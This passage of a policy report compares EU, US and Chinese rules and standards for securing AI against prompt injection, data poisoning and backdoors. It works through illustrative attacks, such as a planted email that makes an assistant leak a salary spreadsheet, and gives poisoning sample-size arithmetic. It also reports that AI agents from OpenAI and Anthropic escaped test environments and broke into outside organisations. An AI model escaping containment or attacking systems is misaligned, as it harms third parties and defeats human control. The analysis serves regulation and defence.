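Article 15(5) doesn't specify how to test a system or how many attacks it must resist. The EU leaves such details to harmonised standards, which acquire their legal effect in stages. The European Ombudsman and Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, describe the process:

1. The Commission asks one or more of the three European standards bodies (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) for a standard to support particular legal provisions.
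2. A technical committee writes a draft, with an annex that matches its requirements to those provisions. Consultants appointed by the Commission check the match.
3. National standards bodies comment on the draft in an enquiry and then normally hold a formal vote.
4. The Commission reviews the finished standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.
5. Authorities then presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers.

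The presumption changes what a provider has to prove. If an authority doubts that a CV tool is secure, a provider that applied a harmonised standard can show that it followed a method the Commission has already reviewed, rather than having to justify its choice of filters, tests and limits from scratch. The provider still has a legal duty to make the tool secure, and the authority can still produce evidence that it is not.

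EN 18286, on quality management, was the first AI Act standard to complete the process. When CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reported its approval, the Commission had not yet cited it, so companies that followed it did not yet have a presumption of conformity. They gained that presumption on 14 October 2026, when the Official Journal published a Commission decision citing the standard, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The standard covers how a provider manages its work, so following it creates no presumption that a particular product resists attacks.

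For most systems listed in Annex III, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. AI in regulated products usually goes through the procedure in the relevant product law. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, by Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, criticises this reliance on other laws because the resulting risk classes don't adequately reflect risks specific to AI. All four authors work for Germany's national accreditation body, which assesses the organisations that carry out conformity assessments.

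### The draft standard for Article 15(5)

The draft standard prEN 18282, published for comment as CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), is meant to support Article 15(5).

The draft has separate subclauses on how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning, model poisoning and the other attacks that the Act names. It covers threats to generative AI, including language models, in a single clause, 10.6, which is about a page long and has no such subdivisions. This leaves little space for indirect prompt injection, but the draft, unlike EN 304 223, defines the term. Clause 3.2.20 describes it as an attack that embeds instructions in data that an AI system later processes.

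The two documents also define data poisoning differently. ETSI limits the term to training datasets, whereas clause 3.2.12 of the draft includes data used "during inference (3.2.21) or retrieval processes". Under the draft, the malicious support ticket that a chatbot finds in a database is therefore data poisoning as well as indirect prompt injection. A planted false refund period would also count as data poisoning, although it contains no instruction. This wider definition closes a gap, because someone has to take measures against the false statement even though nobody trains a model on it. But a contract that refers to both documents would have to specify which definition applies.

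The draft's clause on testing covers resistance to poisoning, adversarial testing, assumptions about what the attacker knows, and acceptance criteria. EN 304 223 requires systems to withstand attacks but leaves most of these points unspecified. The final standard may still not set a maximum attack success rate. Bisconti and Galisai argue that a general AI standard cannot set performance thresholds that suit every sector, since an error rate acceptable in content moderation could be unacceptable in medicine. They propose setting them in standards for particular uses.

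Under the draft standard, if a technique is not reasonably attainable, providers can use another measure and justify it in their technical documentation. The draft also states that no set of measures can eliminate every risk.

The enquiry on prEN 18282 opened on 7 May 2026, and the CEN-CENELEC catalogue entry gave 12 January 2027 as the planned publication date. The public in Germany could comment until 15 July, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). In October, the European Parliament briefing listed EN 18286 as the only published harmonised standard for the AI Act, with the rest still in development. prEN 18282 therefore gave no presumption of conformity in late 2026, and publication in January would not change this without a citation in the Official Journal.

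The standards bodies missed deadlines of April and August 2025 for the AI Act standards. As an exceptional measure to save time, they can skip the formal vote if the enquiry result is positive and leave any comments for the next version (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). A weakness that a national body points out could therefore remain in the version that gives companies a presumption of conformity. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency in how the standards bodies work on AI (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

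### Why EN 304 223 gives no presumption

EN 304 223 is a finished European standard, but following it gives a company no presumption of conformity with the AI Act because the Commission has not cited it for Article 15. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, rather than ETSI, for standards to support the Act. In a report comparing its own work with the Act, ETSI (2025) acknowledges that a standards body "cannot simply choose to publish" a harmonised standard. The Estonian standards catalogue lists "None" under directives or regulations for EN 304 223.

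A provider can still use EN 304 223 as evidence. For example, the provenance records and threat models produced under it could help show that a CV tool meets Article 15(5). The provider would have to explain why those measures were enough, and an authority could disagree without having to overcome a presumption of conformity. EN 304 223 may also complement prEN 18282 because it has some provisions on the security of ordinary IT infrastructure, which prEN 18282 leaves to other standards.

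### Overlap with the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products whether or not they contain AI, so it can apply to AI products that are not high-risk. If a company sells the accountant's email assistant as a program to install, the Act probably covers it. The scope described in the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* includes operating systems and browsers, as well as cloud services that support a product's functions, so the part of the assistant that runs on the seller's servers could also be covered. A chatbot that exists only as a website is more likely to fall outside the Act.

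Some products, such as a CV tool sold as installable software, come under both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act. To reduce duplication, Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act treats a high-risk AI system that meets that Act's security requirements as also meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act. This applies only if the manufacturer's declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires, so the manufacturer still cannot ignore data poisoning.

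The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers, on the basis of a risk assessment, to sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities. This requirement may be difficult to apply to prompt injection, because it is well known that language models can follow planted instructions. If that counted as a vulnerability in itself, the law could keep almost every email assistant off the market. It would be more workable to apply the requirement to the whole product, including the software that limits what the model can do, as suggested earlier for the duty to withstand attacks in EN 304 223.

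Standards for the Cyber Resilience Act are also at an early stage. The first, on general principles, appeared on 18 November 2026, and more than 30 others were in preparation. ETSI was among the bodies the Commission asked to develop these standards, but that does not make EN 304 223 one of them.

### The most capable general-purpose models

Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing. It must also ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

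The voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out how providers can meet these duties and, according to the European Commission (2026), further specifies the Act's requirements. The Code gives no presumption of conformity, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any harmonised standards for general-purpose models. Commitment 8 of the Code requires providers to assign responsibility within the company for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking systemic risks, as *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2026) explains.

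The Code's main security commitment aims to prevent unauthorised access to a model, unauthorised release and theft. A provider must state which attackers it intends to stop, including outsiders and its own staff. The commitment's measures include strict control over who can read or change the model's parameters. The commitment no longer applies once the provider makes those parameters publicly available for download, because anyone can then obtain them.

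These measures protect model weights (the parameters) much more than they protect users from injection. Even if no thief could reach the parameters of the model behind the accountant's assistant, a stranger's email could still make the assistant forward the salary spreadsheet, because the attack needs no access to the parameters.

The Code's access controls give users some protection against hidden functions, because they make it harder for an intruder to change a model before release and plant a backdoor that could reach every customer. The Code also calls for checks for tampering in training data, as part of its measures against insiders. Those checks could catch some poisoning, although the Code does not specify how much they must detect.

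The duties on testing and systemic risk could in principle extend to prompt injection. An attack that spread among millions of agents and made them attack hospitals would clearly be a systemic risk. But the Code concentrates on four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. An injection that leaks email from one accountant's mailbox fits none of these. Article 55 also does not apply to a company that builds an assistant on someone else's model, unless that company itself becomes a provider of a model with systemic risk.

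EU law on AI agents is still unsettled. The European Commission describes its regulatory considerations on agents as preliminary and says it may develop further strategies to address their risks.

### Dates, powers and fines

The EU postponed the high-risk duties in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which is dated 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July. One reason was that the standards were late. The dates are now:

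| Duty | Date | Enforced by | Maximum fine for a large company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 55, models with systemic risk | Applied from 2 August 2025, enforceable from 2 August 2026 | European Commission | €15 million or 3% of annual worldwide turnover |
| Article 15, Annex III systems | 2 December 2027 | National authorities | €15 million or 3% |
| Article 15, AI in Annex I products | 2 August 2028 | National authorities | €15 million or 3% |
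| Cyber Resilience Act, main duties | 11 December 2027 | National authorities | €15 million or 2.5% |

The higher figure is the limit in each case. Under the AI Act, the percentage sets the limit only for companies with a turnover above €500 million. A model provider with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million.

Until December 2027, selling a CV tool that has no defence against injection does not breach Article 15, though data protection law may still require security measures. Systems already on the market by then generally become subject to the high-risk duties only if their design later changes significantly. A provider that launches before then can therefore avoid Article 15 by leaving the design largely unchanged, which is a poor incentive when attacks keep improving.

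The Commission is already using its powers over general-purpose models. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible, had said that from August 2026 providers would have to answer requests for information and, where necessary, give access to their models (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The Commission can also order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. Its first reported requests went to selected developers and covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Nemko Digital, *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*, September 2026).

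### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first test of these powers concerns AI agents that left their test environments in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's models escaped during cybersecurity evaluations by exploiting vulnerabilities, then used a previously unknown flaw to break into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). Anthropic's model Claude reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

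Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the Commission's AI Office. The office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. It asked, among other things, whether developers run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of. On 9 October the Commission also convened its panel of independent scientists to discuss incidents in which people had lost control of models, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*.

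On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

None of these reports attributes either incident to indirect prompt injection or data poisoning. The inquiries concern how developers contain and assess their own models, so even a large fine might not clarify what protection the Act requires against malicious emails.

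The main legal dispute is whether the Act covers these tests. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model or system goes on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced by ETSI, also excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before their release. Some lawyers conclude that the incidents are outside the Commission's authority. People familiar with the Commission's preparations told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

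The exemption is a weak defence if the models were already on the market, because the developer then had a duty to assess and reduce their risks. If they were not, the wording favours the companies. The Act excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but that phrase refers to deliberate trials of an AI system outside a laboratory. Although the agents reached real systems, their developers had meant to keep them inside a closed environment.

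The Commission's best argument is probably the practical one that a duty beginning only at release would come too late for a model that can break into other companies' systems during testing. Under the Code, providers should manage systemic risks throughout a model's life, including before release. If the lawyers are right, however, the EU would need to amend the Act to supervise models before release.

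## United States guidance, control lists and government contracts

In December 2026 the United States had no federal law like Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which will set security requirements for high-risk AI systems regardless of who buys them. Most detailed US advice on securing AI comes from NIST, and private companies don't have to follow it unless a government department writes it into their contract. A regulator can also use the advice to judge whether a company took reasonable care.

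### The Cyber AI Profile

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework is a voluntary list of outcomes that an organisation's security work should achieve, such as keeping protected, tested backups. A profile of the framework explains which outcomes matter most in a particular setting. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) propose a profile for AI in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, numbered IR 8596. They assume that an organisation already has a security programme, and add advice on securing its AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use AI.

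The advice on securing AI systems is the most relevant to the three threats. Each outcome has a proposed priority, with 1 the highest:

| Outcome | Ordinary aim | Advice for AI systems | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID.AM-07 | Keep an inventory of data | Record where datasets came from and how training alters them, since modified data may be a sign of poisoning | 1 |
| PR.AA-05 | Limit access by least privilege | Consider separate permission policies for AI systems | 1 |
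| PR.DS-11 | Keep and test backups | Back up validated models, clean training datasets and configuration files | 2 |
| PR.PS-05 | Prevent unauthorised software from running | Restrict, isolate, supervise or forbid the running of code by AI agents | 2 |

PR.DS-11 is more specific about what to keep than provision 5.2.1-3.1 of EN 304 223, which covers restoring a known good state. In the gardening forum example, a backup of the training data would have given the Developer the stored copies it needed.

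For many outcomes, the only advice for AI systems is that "Standard cybersecurity practices apply." This reflects NIST's general approach in its September 2025 slides, *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*, where it expects the controls for AI to be largely similar to those for any other software. That is reasonable for stolen passwords and altered files, but it fits prompt injection less well because a language model has no equivalent of a parameterised query.

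### How an overlay changes a control

SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of security controls, each with a code, such as AC-06 for least privilege. Federal agencies must apply a selection of these controls to most of their systems, and many other organisations use them by choice. An overlay adapts the selection to one kind of technology. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that an overlay can include controls chosen from the catalogue, modify them, add guidance, and fill in values that the catalogue leaves blank.

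In January 2026 NIST (2026) published an outline of its first AI overlay. It covers predictive AI, which estimates an outcome such as whether a machine will soon fail. The outline fills in a blank in control RA-05, which requires organisations to scan for vulnerabilities:

| Version of RA-05 | When to scan |
|---|---|
| Ordinary control | "organization-defined frequency and/or randomly in accordance with organization-defined process" |
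| Proposed AI overlay | "at system deployment, after significant AI model or pipeline changes", and at intervals based on a risk assessment |

Under the ordinary control, a company that scans every January could retrain its model in March and wait ten months for the next scan, whereas the overlay would require a scan after retraining. EN 304 223 only recommends new security tests after a major update. An ordinary vulnerability scan would still miss a backdoor in the model's parameters.

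NIST does not change the AC-06 requirement but expands its explanation. Least privilege now explicitly applies to AI agents and other software as well as people, and organisations should consider giving separate identities to the services that train and run a model. Likewise, the accountant's email assistant would have its own account instead of using the accountant's login, so a log could show which of them had opened the salary spreadsheet. Megas and colleagues similarly advise granting agents "only the permissions necessary to carry out their role".

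This advice has the same weakness as provision 5.1.2-6 of EN 304 223, because the assistant's role would justify each of its permissions. NIST expects permissions to change over a system's life, but the outline does not suggest reducing them after an agent reads a stranger's message.

The outline covers 11 controls. NIST gives each one a new explanation and also gives RA-05 a new value, but it does not change any of the requirements themselves. Explanations in SP 800-53 are guidance, so an organisation could ignore the new text on AI agents and still meet AC-06.

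NIST is stricter than ETSI about test results. In its explanation of control SA-15(01), it expects organisations not to deploy a model that fails their own quality metrics, which can include resilience to known attacks. Organisations set the passing threshold themselves, as they do under most such rules.

The explanation of SI-03(08) would be a poor template for later overlays. It suggests checking incoming data for commands, much as software detects SQL injection. This can work for a predictive model, which does not follow instructions written in its input, but David C's objection to treating prompt injection like SQL injection applies to language models. One of NIST's examples is a tool that screens job applicants' CVs. A company that replaced the tool's predictive model with a language model would need the generative AI overlay, because the new model might follow instructions hidden in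 a CV.

### Delays and the wait for agent guidance

NIST has proposed overlays for five uses: generative AI, predictive AI, single AI agents, groups of agents working together, and AI development. It plans to cover both agent uses in the final volume, IR 8605D, although injected instructions can do the most damage in agents.

| Document | Latest published version | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber AI Profile, IR 8596 | Preliminary draft, December 2025 | NIST is reviewing comments |
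| Overlay for predictive AI, IR 8605A | Outline, January 2026 | No full draft listed by 20 October 2026 |
| Overlays for generative AI, developers and agents, IR 8605B to D | Concept paper, August 2025 | Drafts planned for 2026 and 2027 |

The overlays are behind schedule. NIST first aimed to publish a full draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In its January outline, NIST moved the target to the third quarter, which ended in June 2026. On 20 October the project's web page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still had only the outline. NIST hopes to finish the whole series in 2027 if it has the resources.

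An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", so NIST changed the project's abbreviation from COSAiS to COSIS and renamed the Cyber AI Profile the Cyber SI Profile. According to NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, the institute held three working sessions on that document in April and May 2026. Documents published before the order keep their old names, so a contract that refers to one needs to include its number.

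### What the 2026 defence act requires

Contracts are the most direct way to make this guidance binding, and Congress has told the Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War) to use them. Two sections of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, deal with the security of AI at the department.

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) concerns the department's own practices. It gave the department 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to adopt a security policy for the AI it uses. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) concerns contractors. It requires the department to develop a security framework for the AI it buys and then make contractors follow it. The two lists of threats differ:

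| Threat | Section 1512, department policy | Section 1513, contractor framework |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Not named, though "supply chain attacks" could include it | Named as a supply chain risk |
| Hidden functions | "model tampering" and "supply chain attacks" | "adversarial tampering" |
| Indirect prompt injection | "adversarial prompt injection" | Not named, though "adversarial tampering" might include it |

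A contractor could therefore argue that the framework need not deal with prompt injection. The argument is weak, because Congress required the framework to cover "all relevant aspects" of security and introduced its list with the word "including".

Section 1513 defines AI technology to include model parameters, development data and the software used to evaluate a system's trustworthiness. This definition is broad enough for rules on provenance records and on backdoors added directly to a model. But the duties fall on organisations that have an agreement with the department. If a contractor builds a product on a model from a public hub, the contractor is covered, but the model's publisher probably isn't.

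Congress also told the department to draw on NIST's SP 800 series where feasible, which could bring the AI overlays into defence contracts. The strictest requirements should give protection similar to that of national security systems. But the department has to tailor its requirements narrowly and weigh their benefits against how much they would slow AI development, so it can set light ones.

### Whether contract rules have followed

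The department's contract rules are in the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS). Section 1513 requires the department to amend the DFARS "or take other similar action", but sets no deadline for the framework or the rules. As of December 2026, there was no sign of a DFARS clause implementing the section.

The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *CMMC for AI?*, expects the framework to apply to contractors through both the DFARS and the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the department's programme for checking contractors' security. The act, however, calls for building on existing programmes such as CMMC only "to the maximum extent feasible".

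CMMC's future has been uncertain since 13 July 2026, when the department suspended the programme's second phase and began a 60-day review (Wakeman, 2026, *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review*). That phase would have introduced certification by outside assessors from 10 November 2026 (SecurityInfoWatch, 2026, *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program*). Contractors still have to assess themselves. On 9 September the department was reviewing industry comments (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). If the department added AI requirements to CMMC in its current form, many contractors would assess their own defences against data poisoning.

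The Department of War can change contract terms quickly, for example through a class deviation, a memo that tells contracting officers to depart from the published regulation. It issued one that cites the CMMC suspension (Department of War, 2026). *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the department also sent its buyers guidance on AI in October, but to support President Trump's directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality".

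Section 1533 of the same act creates a team to set assessment and oversight requirements for the AI models that the department uses. In October 2026, senators from both parties proposed a bill with new reporting requirements for large AI contractors and voluntary guidance (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

None of this applies to civilian departments. They buy under the general Federal Acquisition Regulation, which section 1513 does not change. For cloud services they usually rely on FedRAMP, a programme that assesses suppliers against SP 800-53 controls. A finished AI overlay could enter civilian contracts this way without a new law, but FedRAMP or the buying agency would first have to adopt it.

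### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies with no government customers. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices and does not mention AI or any technical standard.

If a seller tested its email assistant against 20 well-known injections and then advertised it as immune to hidden instructions, the claim would probably be deceptive, because it would be likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. If the seller had made no claim about security, the FTC would instead need to show unfairness, meaning that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh it. The invisible text that Gemini could read in calendar invitations fits the second condition well. The third condition is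 harder to meet when the product is useful and no complete defence exists.

Courts have both supported and limited the FTC's power over data security. In 2015 a federal appeals court let the FTC pursue the hotel group Wyndham for poor data security as an unfair practice. In 2018 another appeals court threw out an FTC order against the laboratory company LabMD because the order demanded reasonable security without specifying what the company had to do. NIST's lists could help the FTC write more precise orders. KPMG (2026) suggests that the voluntary Cyber AI Profile may become a benchmark for regulators, but the profile is a preliminary draft, so it is weak evidence of what a careful company should already have done.

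The FTC sent demands to Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026. Such demands help the commission decide whether to bring a case. They are not findings that either company broke the law, and they set no security standard for other developers.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) used the phrase "morally binding", which has no legal effect, and noted that legislation might follow. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The vice president used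 the occasion to praise working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists the accord's four layers as controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Reuters reported in December that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027.

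None of the four layers is specific to data poisoning, hidden functions or prompt injection. An auditor could confirm that a company follows its own controls without testing how its assistant handles a malicious email. The minimum standards will therefore largely determine whether the audits are useful against these threats. The standards are due before NIST is likely to finish its overlays, so their writers will probably have only drafts and outlines to borrow from.

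The accord could still have some legal effect through the FTC. If a company falsely told customers that outside auditors had checked its controls, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive even though the promise to hire auditors was voluntary.

In August 2026 the White House declined to publish a voluntary framework for evaluating AI models that it had reviewed with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, according to Fortune (2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Because the framework is unpublished, buyers cannot use it to find out how a product was tested.

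The government can nevertheless force a developer to act. Fortune also reported that in June the government placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, which effectively took them off the market, and worked with the company to strengthen their security before release. This was faster and more forceful than any contract clause, but it applied to one developer's models and gave other developers no published requirement to meet.

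### Existing audits, speed and uneven coverage

The best argument for the American approach is that it builds on audits that organisations already undergo. An auditor who checks AC-06 at a government supplier can also ask about AI agents' accounts and permissions, and the supplier does not need a separate AI certificate. Writing a separate overlay for each use also lets NIST be more precise than ETSI, whose provisions have to suit every AI system.

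Supporters also value speed, because NIST can revise a document without waiting for a legislature, though so far NIST has been no faster than ETSI. The UK's provisions became a European standard less than 19 months after their first draft. NIST published its concept paper for the overlays in August 2025 and does not expect to finish them until 2027. Revisions may be quicker once the first versions exist.

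Government purchasing could also make products more secure for other customers. ARI, an advocacy group that campaigned for section 1513, argues that the section's requirements give suppliers a market incentive to build in protection against model theft and data poisoning. Other customers benefit if a supplier sells everyone the same product, but they benefit little if it makes a separate, better protected version for the government or does not sell to the government at all.

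Coverage is the main weakness. The duties of a company that sells an email assistant depend heavily on who buys it:

| Buyer | What could require the seller to protect the assistant against injection |
|---|---|
| Department of Defense | The contract, including any future rules under section 1513 |
| Civilian agency | The contract, including SP 800-53 controls where the agency requires them |
| Private accounting firm | Any terms the firm negotiates, and the FTC Act's general ban on unfair or deceptive practices |

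The accounting firm faces the same malicious emails as the two government buyers, but it has less bargaining power and probably no security staff to draft the terms. If it accepts the seller's standard contract, it may have no enforceable promise about prompt injection.

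## China's numeric tests for training data and model output

China checks many AI services before they reach the public, so their security depends less on what each customer can negotiate. The main standard for those checks, GB/T 45654-2025, sets exact sample sizes and pass marks, which EN 304 223 and the American guidance mostly leave to the organisation.

The standard grew out of *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), technical document TC260-003 from TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee. It is available in English as the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) and took effect as a national standard on 1 November 2025. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek were among the companies that helped draft it. The "T" in its number marks it as a recommended standard, so any legal force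 must come from another source.

### From data source to finished model

The standard applies to service providers, meaning those who offer generative AI to the public through an app, website or API. Its main tests follow the order in which a provider builds a model:

1. Before collecting data from a source, the provider examines a random sample. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", it must not collect from that source.
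2. After collecting the data, the provider samples each source again. If more than 5% is illegal or unhealthy, it must not train on data from that source.
3. The provider filters all the training data, for example with keyword lists, classification software and human reviewers.
4. People examine at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be acceptable. Software examines at least 10% of each type, and at least 98% must be acceptable.
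5. The provider tests the model with at least 1,000 questions. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable, both when people judge them and when software does.

A source can be a web domain, a supplier or an open-source dataset. Illegal and unhealthy information means content with any of 29 listed risks, including incitement to subvert state power, ethnic discrimination, copyright infringement and invasion of privacy. The list for the model's answers adds two more risks, serious inaccuracy and unhelpfulness in sensitive uses such as medicine.

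A separate test checks whether the model refuses the right questions. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of 300 or more questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of another set of 300 or more that it should answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system and history, so a model cannot pass by refusing every sensitive topic.

The main text of the 2025 standard requires the 5% limit for sources and the 90% pass mark for answers. The sample sizes and the 96% and 98% pass marks were requirements in TC260-003, but the 2025 standard moves them to an appendix of reference methods.

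### What the samples can detect

Random samples measure common problems well. If 5% of a text corpus is unacceptable, a sample of 4,000 will contain about 200 unacceptable items. The limit is 160, so the corpus has about a 0.2% chance of passing. A corpus with 3% unacceptable content will almost always pass.

Deliberate poisoning is much rarer in a corpus, since 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. Suppose that an attacker has placed 250 documents in a corpus of one billion. The chance that a random sample of n documents contains at least one of them is approximately:

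P = 1 − (1 − 250/1,000,000,000)^n

| Check | Documents examined | Chance of including a poisoned document | Unacceptable documents allowed in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| By people | 4,000 | 0.1% | 160 |
| By software | 100 million | Over 99.9% | 2 million |

For a 95% chance of seeing even one poisoned document, people would have to read about 12 million.

The software's sample would contain about 25 of the 250 documents, but it looks for the listed risks, and a page of ordinary prose followed by a trigger phrase may contain none of them. Even if the software flagged all 25, the total would be far below the limit of 2 million.

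Checks on individual sources are more likely to catch poisoned pages. In the earlier example of a gardening forum, 300 of the 1,800 pages that the Developer downloaded were suspect. If all 300 were poisoned, they would make up 17% of the source, and a random sample of 20 pages would include at least one of them about 97% of the time. The provider would have to reject the forum if the reviewers recognised the poison and counted it as illegal or unhealthy. False claims might qualify as "false and harmful information", but random tokens probably would not.

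This advantage disappears if the provider treats an entire web crawl as one source. A companion standard on training data, GB/T 45652-2025, may encourage this by requiring each source to supply at least 1% of the data of its type (国家市场监督管理总局, *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能预训练和优化训练数据安全规范*, 2025). Read literally, the rule allows at most 100 sources of Chinese text, whereas a web crawl covers millions of domains.

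The thresholds were mainly a response to unlawful content. The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security". The translators, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), mostly chose "safety" because the standard deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems and much less with deliberate abuse or sabotage.

### Provisions on poisoning, backdoors and injection

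The two standards do mention deliberate attacks, but without sample sizes or pass marks:

| Threat | Provision | Verb | What an assessor examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | GB/T 45652, clause 4 n: detect poisoned data, then repair it or filter it out | Should | System logs, as an optional item |
| Hidden functions | GB/T 45654, clause 5.1 c: regularly check the model for backdoors and deal with any found | Shall | The technical plan and records of the checks |
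| Prompt injection | GB/T 45654, clause 5.3 a: continuously monitor model inputs to prevent attacks such as injection | Shall | Monitoring rules, a detection plan and logs |

Clause 4 n describes two kinds of poisoned data: large amounts of wrongly labelled or irrelevant data that make a model worse in general, and data with particular features that make the model give wrong answers in particular cases. The second description is close to that of a backdoor. The clause is a recommendation and the matching check is optional, so a provider can ignore both and still conform.

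The duty to look for backdoors goes further than anything in EN 304 223 or TC260-003. But the assessor only reads the provider's plan and records, so a provider could run a weak scanner once a year, find nothing and still have the required records. The suggested remedies, fine-tuning and machine unlearning, are also unreliable.

"Injection" probably means different things in the two versions. TC260-003 listed it beside denial-of-service attacks and cross-site scripting, which are ordinary attacks on websites, so it may have meant SQL injection there. The 2025 standard lists it beside data theft and adversarial attacks, so prompt injection is a more natural reading. The clause covers "model input content" in general, so it should include web pages and emails as well as what users type. Unlike ETSI's provision on sanitising inputs, it clearly applies after launch.

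The most useful numeric check against poisoning is of the collection records, which let a provider trace a reported domain. The assessor picks at least 1,000 items that the provider collected itself and checks that each has a collection record with details such as the time and source. If all 1,000 do, the assessor can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of all the self-collected items lack a record. GB/T 45652 also requires the web address of each sample or of the page it came from, which ETSI only recommends.

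### How filing gives the standard force

The legal duty comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which seven government bodies issued in July 2023. Article 17 calls for a security assessment, and SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, says TC260-003 sets a clear standard for this assessment. The filing requirement applies to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. GB/T 45654 does not cover a chatbot that a company builds only for its own staff, because such a chatbot is not a service to the public.

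Under TC260-003, a provider could assess its own service or hire someone else to. The assessment report had to mark every provision as "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable", with evidence. The provider submitted the report when filing. For a self-assessment, the provider's legal representative had to sign the report, along with the people responsible for the overall assessment and for its legal part.

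A service that missed a pass mark was not automatically rejected. Its provider had to explain the failure, and could either prove that a different measure achieved the same result or describe how it would meet the requirement later. The report would then conclude that the service partially met the requirements. Neither TC260-003 nor GB/T 45654 sets a penalty or fixes how many failures the authorities may accept, which leaves much to their judgement.

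Providers go through the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), and the national office completes the filing. A product that only calls an already filed model, for example through an API, needs just a local registration. The CAC's notice of 20 November 2026, 国家网信办's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), gives the totals up to 31 October. The earlier figures are from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026):

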